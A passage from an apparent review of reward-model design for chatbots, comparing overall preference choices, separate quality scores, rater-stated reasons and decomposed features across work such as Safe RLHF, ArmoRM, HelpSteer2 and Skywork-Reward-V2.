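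The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model $R$. The harmlessness rankings train a second model, the cost model $C$, which gives higher numbers to more harmful responses. Its loss for a pair has three terms:

$$L_C = -\log\sigma\big(C(y_h)-C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_h\,C(y_h)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, $y_h$ is the more harmful response and $y_l$ the less harmful one, and $s$ is +1 for a response marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The first term is the usual comparison. The other two push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. A comparison alone can't do that, because both responses in a pair may be safe, or both unsafe.

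The chatbot then learns to maximise its average reward while keeping its average cost, plus a margin $d$ that the developer sets, at or below zero. Training enforces the limit through a multiplier $\lambda$, which acts as an adjustable price on harm:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

$J_R$ is the average reward, $J_C$ is the average cost plus $d$, and $\theta$ stands for the chatbot's parameters. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also process images, updates the multiplier by $\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\lambda_k J_C$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$, a $J_C$ of 0.5 raises the multiplier to 1.05, and a $J_C$ of −0.5 lowers it to 0.95.

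Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response answers in full, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. Suppose the full answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 3, while the refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of −2. The full answer scores higher when $\lambda$ is 0.1, by 1.7 to −0.8, but the refusal scores higher when $\lambda$ is 1, by 1 to −1. The order changes when $\lambda$ is 0.6. A developer doesn't have to find that value in advance, because $\lambda$ keeps rising during training for as long as the chatbot is too harmful on average.

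The team started from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that gave harmful answers to 53.08% of the evaluation prompts. After three rounds of training, that rate fell to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the chatbot much more helpful. The improvement can't all be attributed to separate labels, because those rounds included new prompts that researchers had designed to provoke harmful answers.

Two smaller comparisons better isolate the effect of the design. In the first, Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers for a single overall preference on the round-one responses. Agreement among the workers was 61.65%, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when workers judged the two separately. A chatbot trained on the single preferences became more helpful but improved far less on harmlessness. In the second, they kept both models but replaced the adjustable multiplier with a fixed weight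 on cost, trying seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, did worse than the multiplier. GPT-4 judged these results.

The agreement figures are striking because NVIDIA's raters did not agree more about narrow qualities than about the overall verdict. Safety may be a special case because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when a request is dangerous, and a rater who has to give a single verdict must decide which comes first. That conflict rarely arises when raters compare answers to harmless questions, such as questions about planets.

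Individual responses can still fail when the average cost is within the limit. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 have an average cost of −0.1, which meets the limit when $d$ is zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee that the trained chatbot meets its limit, and proposes a version that meets it with a stated probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades off reward against cost as the chatbot generates text, without retraining it. Both papers keep the separate cost model.

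### Weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights are a poor fit for a general chatbot, since safety matters more for a question about poisons than for one about fractions. ArmoRM, the reward model of Wang, Xiong and their co-authors, has a second, smaller network, called a gating network, that takes the prompt $x$ and outputs a non-negative weight $g_k(x)$ for each dimension $k$. The weights sum to 1.

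ArmoRM has 19 regression heads, trained on eight datasets. Human raters scored HelpSteer's 35,000 responses on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. GPT-4 rated the 240,000 responses in UltraFeedback, the largest of the eight datasets. Much of ArmoRM's training data on separate qualities therefore comes from another language model rather than from people.

Most of the 19 scores rise with verbosity. Because the gating network can't assign a negative weight, it would have no way to cancel this out, so the developers correct each score first:

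$$z'_k = z_k - \lambda_k\, z_{\text{verbosity}}, \qquad R = \sum_k g_k(x)\, z'_k$$

They choose $\lambda_k$ so that the corrected score has zero correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. If helpfulness and verbosity have the same spread and an ordinary correlation of 0.5, then $\lambda_k$ is 0.5. (ArmoRM uses rank correlation, which would give a slightly different value.) In the Venus example, A scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity, and B scores 3 on both. After the correction, both score 1.5 for helpfulness.

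The correction does not distinguish padding from useful detail. If longer answers in the reference data tend to be more helpful because they contain more of what users need, the formula subtracts that benefit too. Even when the correlation is zero on average, a bias can remain on particular kinds of prompt, because the formula applies the same $\lambda_k$ to a request for a one-word answer and a request for an essay.

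In 2024, ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, while a Bradley-Terry model with the same 8-billion-parameter base scored 83.6. ArmoRM's largest gains were on reasoning (97.3 against 86.4) and difficult chat comparisons (76.8 against 65.1), and it did slightly worse on easy chat. It nearly matched NVIDIA's 340B model, which scored 89.3. This is the strongest result for separate dimensions from that period, but ArmoRM also had more training data than the Bradley-Terry model.

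ArmoRM's developers, however, built it on the same Bradley-Terry model, which they froze, and trained only the heads and the gating network. All 19 scores are computed in a simple way from the output of a network that had already learned from overall preferences, so training on single labels can't have erased everything about the separate qualities. In this case, at least, the problem was partly how the Bradley-Terry model combined the information it had represented.

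*reward-lens* (2026) compared the internal workings of ArmoRM with those of Skywork-Reward, an 8-billion-parameter model that gives one score. On pairs that test verbosity, Skywork's preference formed about 93% of the way through its layers. ArmoRM's formed at about 68%, though that point varied much more from pair to pair. The paper attributes this to ArmoRM's several objectives, but the comparison can't establish that because the models also differ in training data. ArmoRM's 19 scores don't show how the network arrived at them.

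### Adding a reason tag to the training loss

None of these methods uses a rater's statement of what decided the choice. In principle a tag fits in easily. Suppose the chosen response leads on dimension $k$ by $\Delta_k$, which is negative if it trails. The dimension contributes $w_k\Delta_k$ to the gap in reward, and the larger the contribution, the likelier the tag:

$$P(\text{tag}=k) = \frac{e^{\beta w_k \Delta_k}}{\sum_j e^{\beta w_j \Delta_j}}, \qquad L = -\log \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\Delta_k\Big) - \log P(\text{tag})$$

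This is an illustration, as no published chatbot reward model appears to train on raters' tags this way. It adapts Basu and colleagues' tag formula by keeping the direction of each contribution.

Our rater chose B and tagged "layout" as the deciding quality. The table shows the formula's results, with $\beta$ set to 1, for the three sets of weights that explained the choice equally well.

| What the rater weighs | Loss from the choice | Probability of the tag "layout" | Loss from the tag | Total loss |
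|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.31 | 49% | 0.71 | 1.02 |
| Detail only | 0.31 | 21% | 1.55 | 1.86 |
| Layout only | 0.31 | 58% | 0.55 | 0.86 |

The choice can't distinguish between the three explanations. The tag counts against "detail only" but does much less to separate the other two. If the explanations started out equally likely, their probabilities after the tag would be 38% for "all three", 17% for "detail only" and 45% for "layout only". The developer would need another pair of responses to tell whether the rater cares about correctness at all.

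The result also depends on $\beta$, which measures how reliably people tag. When $\beta$ is 3, the probability of the tag under "detail only" drops to 5%. Basu and colleagues estimated such values in a pilot study and found, to their surprise, that people also chose between two drives more consistently when they had to name a feature. The reliability estimate for the choices rose from 1.6 to 5.65. Being asked for a reason may have made people look more carefully, but the system had also picked easier pairs for that condition, which differed in only a few features.

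Other work on learning from people has tried related ideas. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) has people say which of two mushrooms they prefer overall and which one's size they prefer, and trains on a weighted sum of the two losses. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot assigns each feature a number for how much the person attended to it, and a zero removes the feature from the calculation. A zero for correctness would suit a rater who never noticed the error about the Sun. Under the "all three" weights, ignoring correctness raises B's lead from 1 to 3 and the probability of choosing B from 73% to 95%, so the choice no longer suggests that the rater tolerates errors.

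The closest published method for language models doesn't ask raters why they preferred a response. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), a language model reads a labelled pair and picks from a list the feature the rater probably prioritised. This is inexpensive, but the label is a guess about the rater's reason.

A developer would also have to decide how to use the tags. A model trained on the loss above learns to reward layout because layout decided the rater's preference. A company that wants accurate answers might prefer to give less weight to every pair tagged "layout".

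### What reasons did for simulated robots

The best controlled evidence that reasons can keep a reward model from learning the wrong thing comes from robotics. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built simulated tasks in which a robot arm must handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube in each task always had the same colour, so the choices fitted "prefer the larger cube" and "prefer the red cube" equally well. They swapped the colours for the test.

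Their method, ReCouPLe, turns both the robot's movement and the stated reason ("the cube is larger") into vectors, $\phi$ and $\psi$. It splits the movement's vector into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

Each part yields a share of the reward. One loss uses the Bradley-Terry formula to require that the share along the reason explain the choice by itself. In the stricter of two versions, a second loss penalises any difference between the two movements in the remaining share. The model can then explain the choice by colour only if colour has leaked into the direction for size. A third loss term keeps the whole reward from collapsing into the part along the reason.

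The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct movement higher in an experiment with two tasks, picking up the cube and placing it.

| Training | Picking, usual colours | Picking, colours swapped | Placing, usual colours | Placing, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 95% | 60% | 100% | 82% |
| Choices plus a simple extra loss for the reason | 94% | 62% | 100% | 80% |
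| ReCouPLe, stricter version | 99% | 82% | 100% | 94% |

More comparisons barely helped the first two models. With 2,000 pairs for each task, twice the original number, ReCouPLe reached 91% on picking with swapped colours. When only a quarter of the pairs included a reason, it still scored 78%, compared with 54% for a model trained on that task's choices alone. When the robot worked from camera images, ReCouPLe scored 71% on picking with swapped colours, compared with 17% for a model trained on choices alone. But with four tasks, ReCouPLe scored lower on pulling the cube, at 86% compared with 91% for a model trained on choices alone.

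As the middle row of the table shows, adding a loss for the reason achieved almost nothing when the model could still use colour. When Hwang and colleagues removed the penalty on the remaining share from their method, average accuracy with swapped colours fell from 87% to 73%. A chatbot reward model like the tag model above would probably need a similar restriction to benefit much from tags.

The result may not carry over to chatbots, because nobody in these experiments had to explain a choice. The researchers wrote the reason for the cube tasks, and it was always true. In a second set of tasks, they drew each reason at random with a formula like the tag model's, which favours whatever contributed most to the true reward. Real raters can misjudge their own motives or write whatever reason fits the guidelines. A false reason could do more damage under ReCouPLe than under ordinary training,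 because the method trains the model to attribute the choice to that reason.

Detail and length are also harder to separate than size and colour. Responses that explain more usually have more words, so if a rater prefers B "because it explains more", the direction for that reason may include length. The strict penalty is a problem even when the rater gives an honest reason. If our rater tags "layout", the penalty pushes the model to treat A and B as equal in everything else, including the error about the Sun. The looser version of ReCouPLe requires only that the difference along the reason exceed the rest. This suits cases with several reasons better, but on the swapped cubes it did little better than training on choices alone.

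### Choosing the weights

The most serious objection to separate dimensions is that someone still has to decide how much each one counts. Zhou and colleagues argue that a list of scores can't determine what a system should do without a rule for which objectives apply in a given situation and which can override the others.

The methods above get their rules from different sources. Safe RLHF adjusts its multiplier automatically, but only to meet a limit the developer has already set, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) notes. NVIDIA searched for the HelpSteer2 weights that gave the highest accuracy on RewardBench, then reported accuracy on the same test. To that extent, the weights reflect RewardBench's labels for which response is better, not the judgment of HelpSteer2's raters. Precision hardly mattered, since whole-number weights lowered the 340B model's score by only 0.2 points. That may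 mean that few of the test pairs had responses that were each better on a different quality.

People could also state the weights themselves, but in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024), users' own rankings of features predicted their choices poorly. A more common solution is to fit the weights to overall choices. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) has a language model score each response on several features, then uses logistic regression to find the weights that best predict which response people preferred. ArmoRM trains its gating network on about a million overall preferences. Both methods bring back some of the original ambiguity. If raters tend to choose longer answers, the fitted weights will be higher for whichever qualities correlate with length, and the three explanations of our rater's choice will remain equally good.

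Advocates can reply that a reward model trained only on overall preferences makes the same trade-offs, but they are hidden among its billions of parameters. In the HelpSteer2 model, anyone can see that a point of verbosity lowers the score half as much as a point of correctness raises it, and a developer who disagrees can change the weight without collecting new data. This is a strong argument for fixed weights but a weaker one for ArmoRM, whose 19 weights change with every prompt and come from the same kind of unexplained choices that separate scores were supposed to improve on.

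## The case for learning from overall choices alone

ArmoRM's developers had scores on 19 qualities, but they still needed about a million overall choices to decide how much each quality should count. Advocates of learning from overall choices alone see little reason to collect anything else if the trade-offs have to be learned from choices anyway.

Choosing between two responses takes a rater one judgement, while HelpSteer2's raters gave ten scores before they compared anything. Choices from different projects are also easy to combine, because "this response beat that one" means roughly the same thing everywhere, whereas nobody can merge HelpSteer2's five scales with PRISM's seven sliders. And a reward model that learns from choices doesn't depend on raters' accounts of their own motives. Suppose our rater picks the long answer about Venus for its headings but writes that it is "more accurate".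 The choice still accurately records the preference, even though the stated reason is false. A developer who later wants to know which qualities mattered can try to work them out from the choices.

### Three kinds of label on the same responses

Datasets usually differ in their prompts, responses and raters as well as in their labels, which makes it hard to tell which kind of label works best. HelpSteer2 and its preference release avoid this problem because the raters scored and compared the same pairs of responses and justified their preferences. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench's 2,985 comparisons.

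One group of models predicts scores, either all five or helpfulness alone. Another learns from 6,766 overall preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss. Two variants of that loss also use the strength of the preference, $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If $\Delta r$ is the winner's lead in reward, the variants are

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta r - m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta r)$$

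Suppose the raters call B "better" and the model scores it one point higher than A. The ordinary loss is 0.31, the margin loss is 1.31 and the scaled loss is 0.63. The margin loss pushes the model towards a lead of more than two points. The scaled loss has the same effect as training on the pair twice.

The remaining models are "pairwise justifiers". They read both responses, write a justification like the raters' and then name the better response.

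| What the model learned from | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five scores | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Helpfulness score only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Preferences, ordinary loss | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Preferences, margin loss | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Preferences, scaled loss | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
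| Helpfulness score, then preferences with ordinary loss | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Helpfulness score, then preferences with margin loss | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness score, then preferences with scaled loss | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | **94.1** | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |
| Up to three justifications per pair | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
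| One justification per pair | 86.1 | 96.1 | 71.7 | 89.5 | 87.2 |
| Justifications, without extra copies in swapped order | 86.8 | 95.8 | 76.1 | 89.5 | 86.0 |
| Only the sentence naming the better response | 88.4 | 96.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 |
| Only the label "1" or "2" | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |

The best model trained on scores alone and the best trained on preferences alone performed almost equally well, at 93.0 and 92.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters less than whether training uses all the information in them, including the strength of each preference. A model that learned only the helpfulness score did 0.6 points better overall than one that also learned the four separate dimensions, although the five-score model did better on hard chat.

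For their best model, the researchers trained the helpfulness-only model further on preferences with the scaled loss. They then multiplied the change in each parameter from this second stage by 1.52. They chose that factor after trying 29 values, so some of the last 0.4 points may be due to luck. The resulting model ranked first on a leaderboard of more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024.

Scores and preferences probably work well together because they measure slightly different things. The gap between two responses' helpfulness scores correlated with the preference at 0.90, but when the two scores were equal, raters still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of cases. Both labels are overall judgements, since HelpSteer2's guidelines define helpfulness as overall quality. The comparison supports using overall judgements, but not necessarily choices alone. It also can't show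 whether raters would have chosen equally well without first scoring each response for correctness.

Learning to write justifications made the models worse at choosing overall. A justifier that learned only to output the winner's number scored 90.0, compared with 88.1 for one that learned to give reasons first. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns why a response is better more effectively by working it out itself than from people's explanations. Giving reasons raised accuracy from 80.0 to 82.2 on hard chat, the category closest to the training data, but lowered it most on mathematics and code. The researchers caution that a larger dataset, or more structured instructions to raters, might give a different result.

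Preference training also has a practical drawback, because its rewards are harder to interpret. The score-trained models' outputs mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means "perfectly helpful", so a developer can discard every response that scores below 3. The winning model's rewards ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and are meaningful only when compared with rewards for other responses to the same prompt.

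NVIDIA also used the winning model to train a chatbot. The chatbot's score on Arena Hard, where GPT-4 Turbo judges responses to difficult prompts, rose from 55.7 to 85.0. Its responses on another test got 27% longer, but its score also rose from 38.1 to 57.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for length, so longer responses can't explain the whole gain.

### Learning from choices and scores together

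Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why SMORM's overall head, which learns from choices, might benefit from sharing a network with heads that learn from scores. If $r_s$ is the overall head's score for a response and $r_m$ is the average of the attribute heads' scores, then

$$r_m \ge c\, r_s - \varepsilon$$

A higher overall score guarantees a higher minimum average across the attributes. If $c$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 1, an overall score of 6 guarantees an average of at least 2, and a score of 4 guarantees at least 1. The main assumption is that whatever distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones tends to go with higher attribute scores.

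This guarantee is weak because a response with a higher minimum can still have a lower average. The theorem also assumes that the network's representations are bounded, so some $\varepsilon$ is always large enough to make the inequality true, and the guarantee is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small. Even the response with the higher average can have a serious fault. The short answer about Venus averages 2.4 on HelpSteer2's five scales, while the long one, which makes a false claim about the Sun, averages 2.8.

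According to a second theorem, joint training should reduce the error of both kinds of head, given enough data, because each set of labels helps to fit the network that the heads share. The proof assumes that one set of network parameters is right for both tasks.

The test results mostly match this prediction. When Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 40,000 choices as well as HelpSteer2's scores, the average of its attribute heads rose from 66.0 to 79.9 on RewardBench and from 52.0 to 64.4 on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can detect subtle errors and avoid favoring attractive style. An 8B version matched ArmoRM on RewardBench with about 20,000 scored responses instead of 585,000, though it started from a newer Llama model.

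Both benchmarks test whether a model can pick the better response overall, not whether its correctness head measures correctness or its verbosity head measures verbosity. Training on choices may have improved the attribute heads partly by making them more like the overall head. That would raise accuracy but make the heads less useful to a developer who wants to know why a response scored well.

It is also unclear why the scores help the overall head. Gemma 2B's overall head improved from 64.2 to 71.0, but more than half of the gain came from the safety category, and HelpSteer2 has no scale for safety. A competing method with no dimension labels reached 69.5 on the same choices by also training the network to write responses. With ten times as many choices, and UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings instead of HelpSteer2's, SMORM scored 72.8, the competing method 71.5 and ordinary training 68.2. Much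 of the benefit may therefore come from giving the network any second task. SMORM's results are a reason to collect some dimension scores, but advocates of overall choices can reply that a small set is enough and that other methods come close without any.

### Finding the dimensions afterwards

Developers may want to inspect separate qualities even if a reward model doesn't need them for training. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, extract a decomposed reward model, with a separate score for each dimension, from ordinary choices:

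1. Run the chosen and rejected responses through an existing reward model and record its internal representation, $\phi$, of each.
2. Subtract one from the other to get $z = \phi_{\text{chosen}} - \phi_{\text{rejected}}$.
3. Apply principal component analysis to the differences from all pairs. The first component, $w_1$, is the direction in which the differences vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones.
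4. Use each component as a separate reward, $r_i = w_i^\top \phi$. Components have no natural sign, so both $w_i$ and $-w_i$ are candidates.
5. For a new user or quality, collect a few choices, measure each component's Bradley-Terry loss $L_i$ on them, and give it the weight $e^{-L_i}/\sum_j e^{-L_j}$.

Luo and colleagues used 550,000 pairs and kept the first 100 components. In a Gemma 2B reward model, one component matched 96% of test choices about humour, compared with 69% for a single reward trained on the same pairs. The 96% is inflated because it is the best of 100 results on a small test set. No component beat the single reward on safety.

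The fifth step gives a fairer test. With only five example choices for each of five qualities, including humour, storytelling and scientific rigour, average accuracy rose from 71.4% to 90.0%. But 100 random directions, weighted the same way, reached 84.8%, so most of the gain came from having many directions and a few relevant examples. The components made more difference with a Llama 3 8B reward model, where they reached 93.1%, compared with 84.4% for the single reward and 87.5% for the better of two sets of random directions.

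The choices have little influence on the components. Principal component analysis uses the products $zz^\top$, which stay the same if the winner and loser swap places, so the choices affect the calculation only when the method subtracts the average difference. The components therefore mainly describe how the responses differ, and people's preferences enter the method through the existing reward model and the weights.

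Components also don't have to match qualities anyone would put on a form. Suppose responses vary equally in detail and layout, and the differences in the two have a correlation of 0.5. The first component is then "more of both", which accounts for 75% of the variation, and the second is "more of one and less of the other", so neither component corresponds to detail or layout alone.

A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from a few features in a longer list, doesn't require its features to be at right angles. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, trained one on each of seven preference datasets. They converted each response to a vector with a text-embedding model, subtracted one vector from the other in every pair, and used the autoencoder to represent each difference with an average of four features out of 32. A language model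 then read five pairs in which a feature was strong and wrote a description of the feature, such as "uses emojis". The researchers kept a feature only if a second model, using the description alone, could tell to a statistically significant degree which responses had it. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each feature changed a response's chance of winning, holding length constant.

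On average, these features captured 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. They also revealed a problem in data from LMArena, a website where the public votes between chatbots. Refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the winner in such pairs was often unsafe. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which this feature was strongest, a reward model's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%). Its other abilities did not get worse. They found and fixed the problem without asking voters for their reasons.

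In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) build the features into the reward model itself. Their model, SARM, keeps the first half of a Llama 3 model's layers and feeds their output into an autoencoder already trained on ordinary web text. Each feature has a strength $z_i$ and a learned weight $w_i$, and the reward is $\sum_i w_i z_i$. The version built on Llama 3 8B has 65,536 features, with at most 192 active at once. It learned its weights from about 80,000 choices with the Bradley-Terry loss.

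SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above the 72.5 of the next-best model in the comparison. Replacing its trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4, so the learned features seem to help. A developer can also adjust these features. Changing the weight on one safety feature raised the rewards of safe answers to dangerous requests and left other rewards largely unchanged.

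### Names that come after the fact

All of these methods find a pattern first and name it later. Luo and colleagues identified each component by the test category in which it scored best and did not examine the components individually. GPT-4o named SARM's features, and some of the names are imprecise. The feature "Derogatory and offensive" also responds to a mild joke about three nationalities in a bar, and "Ethical considerations" responds to a stock closing line that invites further questions. *SparseRM* (2025) takes its names from a public catalogue of features. Of the ten features most useful for telling true statements from false ones, only four had names related to judging correctness, including "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling".

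An accurate feature name can also mislead readers about why raters chose as they did. In Meta's Community Alignment data, an emphasis on sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with what the user had asked, so raters probably rejected these responses for being off topic. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A short question to the raters could have revealed their reason.

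Some raters had explained their choices, which allowed a partial check. A language model compared 5,000 of those explanations with the features active in each pair and found at least one match in 60.4% of cases. It also found a match in 33.3% of cases when the researchers replaced the active features with random inactive ones, so its standard for a match was fairly generous.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* instead looks for written principles that let a language model reproduce the raters' choices. These principles are easy to read, but reproducing a choice with one doesn't show that the rater followed it. For example, all three sets of weights in the table about Venus would reproduce the same choice.

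Correctness is especially hard to recover from overall choices. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, because text embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is right. Their method might detect the headings in the long answer about Venus, but it would probably miss the error about the Sun. The qualities that are easiest to recover from choices are often ones that reward models already rely on too much.

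### Choices on a large scale

The most impressive evidence for overall choices comes from the company Skywork AI. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and selected 26 million of them. They trained eight reward models, with up to 8 billion parameters, using only the Bradley-Terry loss. The best of those trained only on the selected pairs scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2, compared with 73.6 for SARM and 66.5 for ArmoRM. An experimental version scored 86.5 after also training on discarded pairs with the winner and loser swapped.

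The model trained only on selected pairs also did much better on the problem separate dimensions were supposed to solve. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench when both answers have equally good style and when the worse answer has better style.

| Reward model | Main training labels | Equal style | Worse answer has better style |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | Scores on 19 qualities, plus choices | 71.5 | 55.8 |
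| NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 model, 340B | Five scores | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| NVIDIA's winning HelpSteer2-Preference model, 70B | Helpfulness scores, then choices | 76.5 | 47.8 |
| Skywork's earlier model, 27B | Choices | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 8B | 26 million selected choices | 95.0 | 86.5 |

Among the older models, those trained on separate qualities were somewhat less affected by style. NVIDIA's 70B model, which had led RewardBench, was wrong more than half the time when the worse answer had the more appealing style. This weakens any conclusion from NVIDIA's comparison of training methods, which relied on RewardBench alone. Liu and colleagues also found that improvements on RewardBench above a score of about 80 often did not lead to better results on other tests. But their own model shows that a developer can greatly reduce the effect of style without training on separate qualities,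 if the overall choices are good enough.

Getting good preference data required selecting choices as well as collecting them. Adding 12 million unselected pairs didn't improve on the initial model, whereas training on about 290,000 pairs from an early version of the selected data was enough to beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Human annotators helped with the first stage of selection, which covered fewer than a million pairs. Reward models and language models selected the rest by checking whether the existing labels agreed with what they had learned from the human-verified data. Most of the 26 million labels are therefore not fresh human judgements. Choices are cheap to collect, but checking them adds to the cost.

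Liu and colleagues train their reward model without dimension labels. They reduce each example to a conversation, the preferred response and the rejected one, so training doesn't use any scores from the original datasets. Separate qualities do matter during labeling, when a language model lists the qualities a user would want for each pair and explains how to judge that case. Annotators consult these notes, and the system uses them to find more pairs like those the reward model gets wrong.

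In a small experiment, the researchers measured the effect of this help. The initial reward model averaged 71.0 across the benchmarks. New labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average to 71.4. Labels made with the notes on desired qualities raised it to 72.1, and labels made with the full procedure, which required searching the web to check factual claims and running code to test it, raised it to 74.2. The three sets of pairs had differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the 0.7-point gain from the notes may be mostly chance. The further 2.1-point gain from checking facts and code is less likely to be chance. A rater who looks up which planet is closest to the Sun may switch from B to A, and the reward model then learns from a better label without anyone recording the reason.

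This procedure is less suited to matters of taste, because annotators follow guidance written for each pair instead of their own preferences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting labels may not represent minority views. The procedure works best where there is a right answer, as there was for about three-quarters of their pairs.

Some developers check part of a model's output without a reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA trains models in stages. Reinforcement learning from human feedback comes first and makes responses better and less wordy. Later stages check mathematics answers with rules and programming answers by running the code. One of the team's prompt templates has a model write an inferior response for the reward model's training data, presumably to provide the losing half of a pair without a rater. When a program can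 check an answer, developers have little need for raters' scores on correctness. Most questions put to a chatbot can't be checked this way, and for those the reward model still depends on whether the people or models making the choices noticed the mistakes.

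## The case for asking raters for concrete criteria

Supporters of concrete criteria want raters to write or rate notes on what a good response to the particular prompt should do, like the notes that guided Skywork's annotators, and want the results kept as labels. They agree that a bare choice leaves out too much, but they object to fixed lists of qualities, which apply the same few words to every prompt. Two raters can both care about helpfulness and still choose different responses, because one wants a thorough answer and the other a quick one. A criterion such as "names the planet and gives the reason in two or three sentences" is much harder to interpret in two ways, and anyone can check whether a response meets it. The finding in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* about requests for shorter or longer responses also supports this view.

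### Why raters disagree

Much of the evidence against fixed lists comes from pairs that divide raters. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied such pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including those that NVIDIA dropped from HelpSteer2 because raters disagreed so much. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different responses, unless every rater called it a tie or had only a slight preference. By this standard, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverged.

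The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset and could assign more than one cause to a pair. Their kappa was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, which is respectable given that labels matched only if they contained exactly the same causes.

| Cause | What raters disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
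|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors | Whether there is a mistake, or how much it matters | 14% | 24% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
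| Refusal against refusal | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Compliance against refusal | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Refusals because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |

For example, MultiPref's raters disagreed over two responses to a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, where one response had 356 words and the other had 53. A rater who dislikes long answers has no natural place to record that under MultiPref's helpfulness or truthfulness ratings, and the harmlessness rating is of little use for choosing between two refusals that differ in tone. HelpSteer2 has scales for verbosity and complexity, but none for format, taste or the interpretation of an ambiguous prompt.

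The table is limited evidence of raters' reasons. The researchers assigned the causes, and the difference they noticed may not be the one that decided the raters' choice. The samples are small enough that each of the larger percentages could be off by ten points or more. Because the samples contain only disputed pairs, they show what raters disagree about, which may not be what they care about most. If everyone rejects answers with obvious mistakes, correctness will decide many choices but rarely appear in the table.

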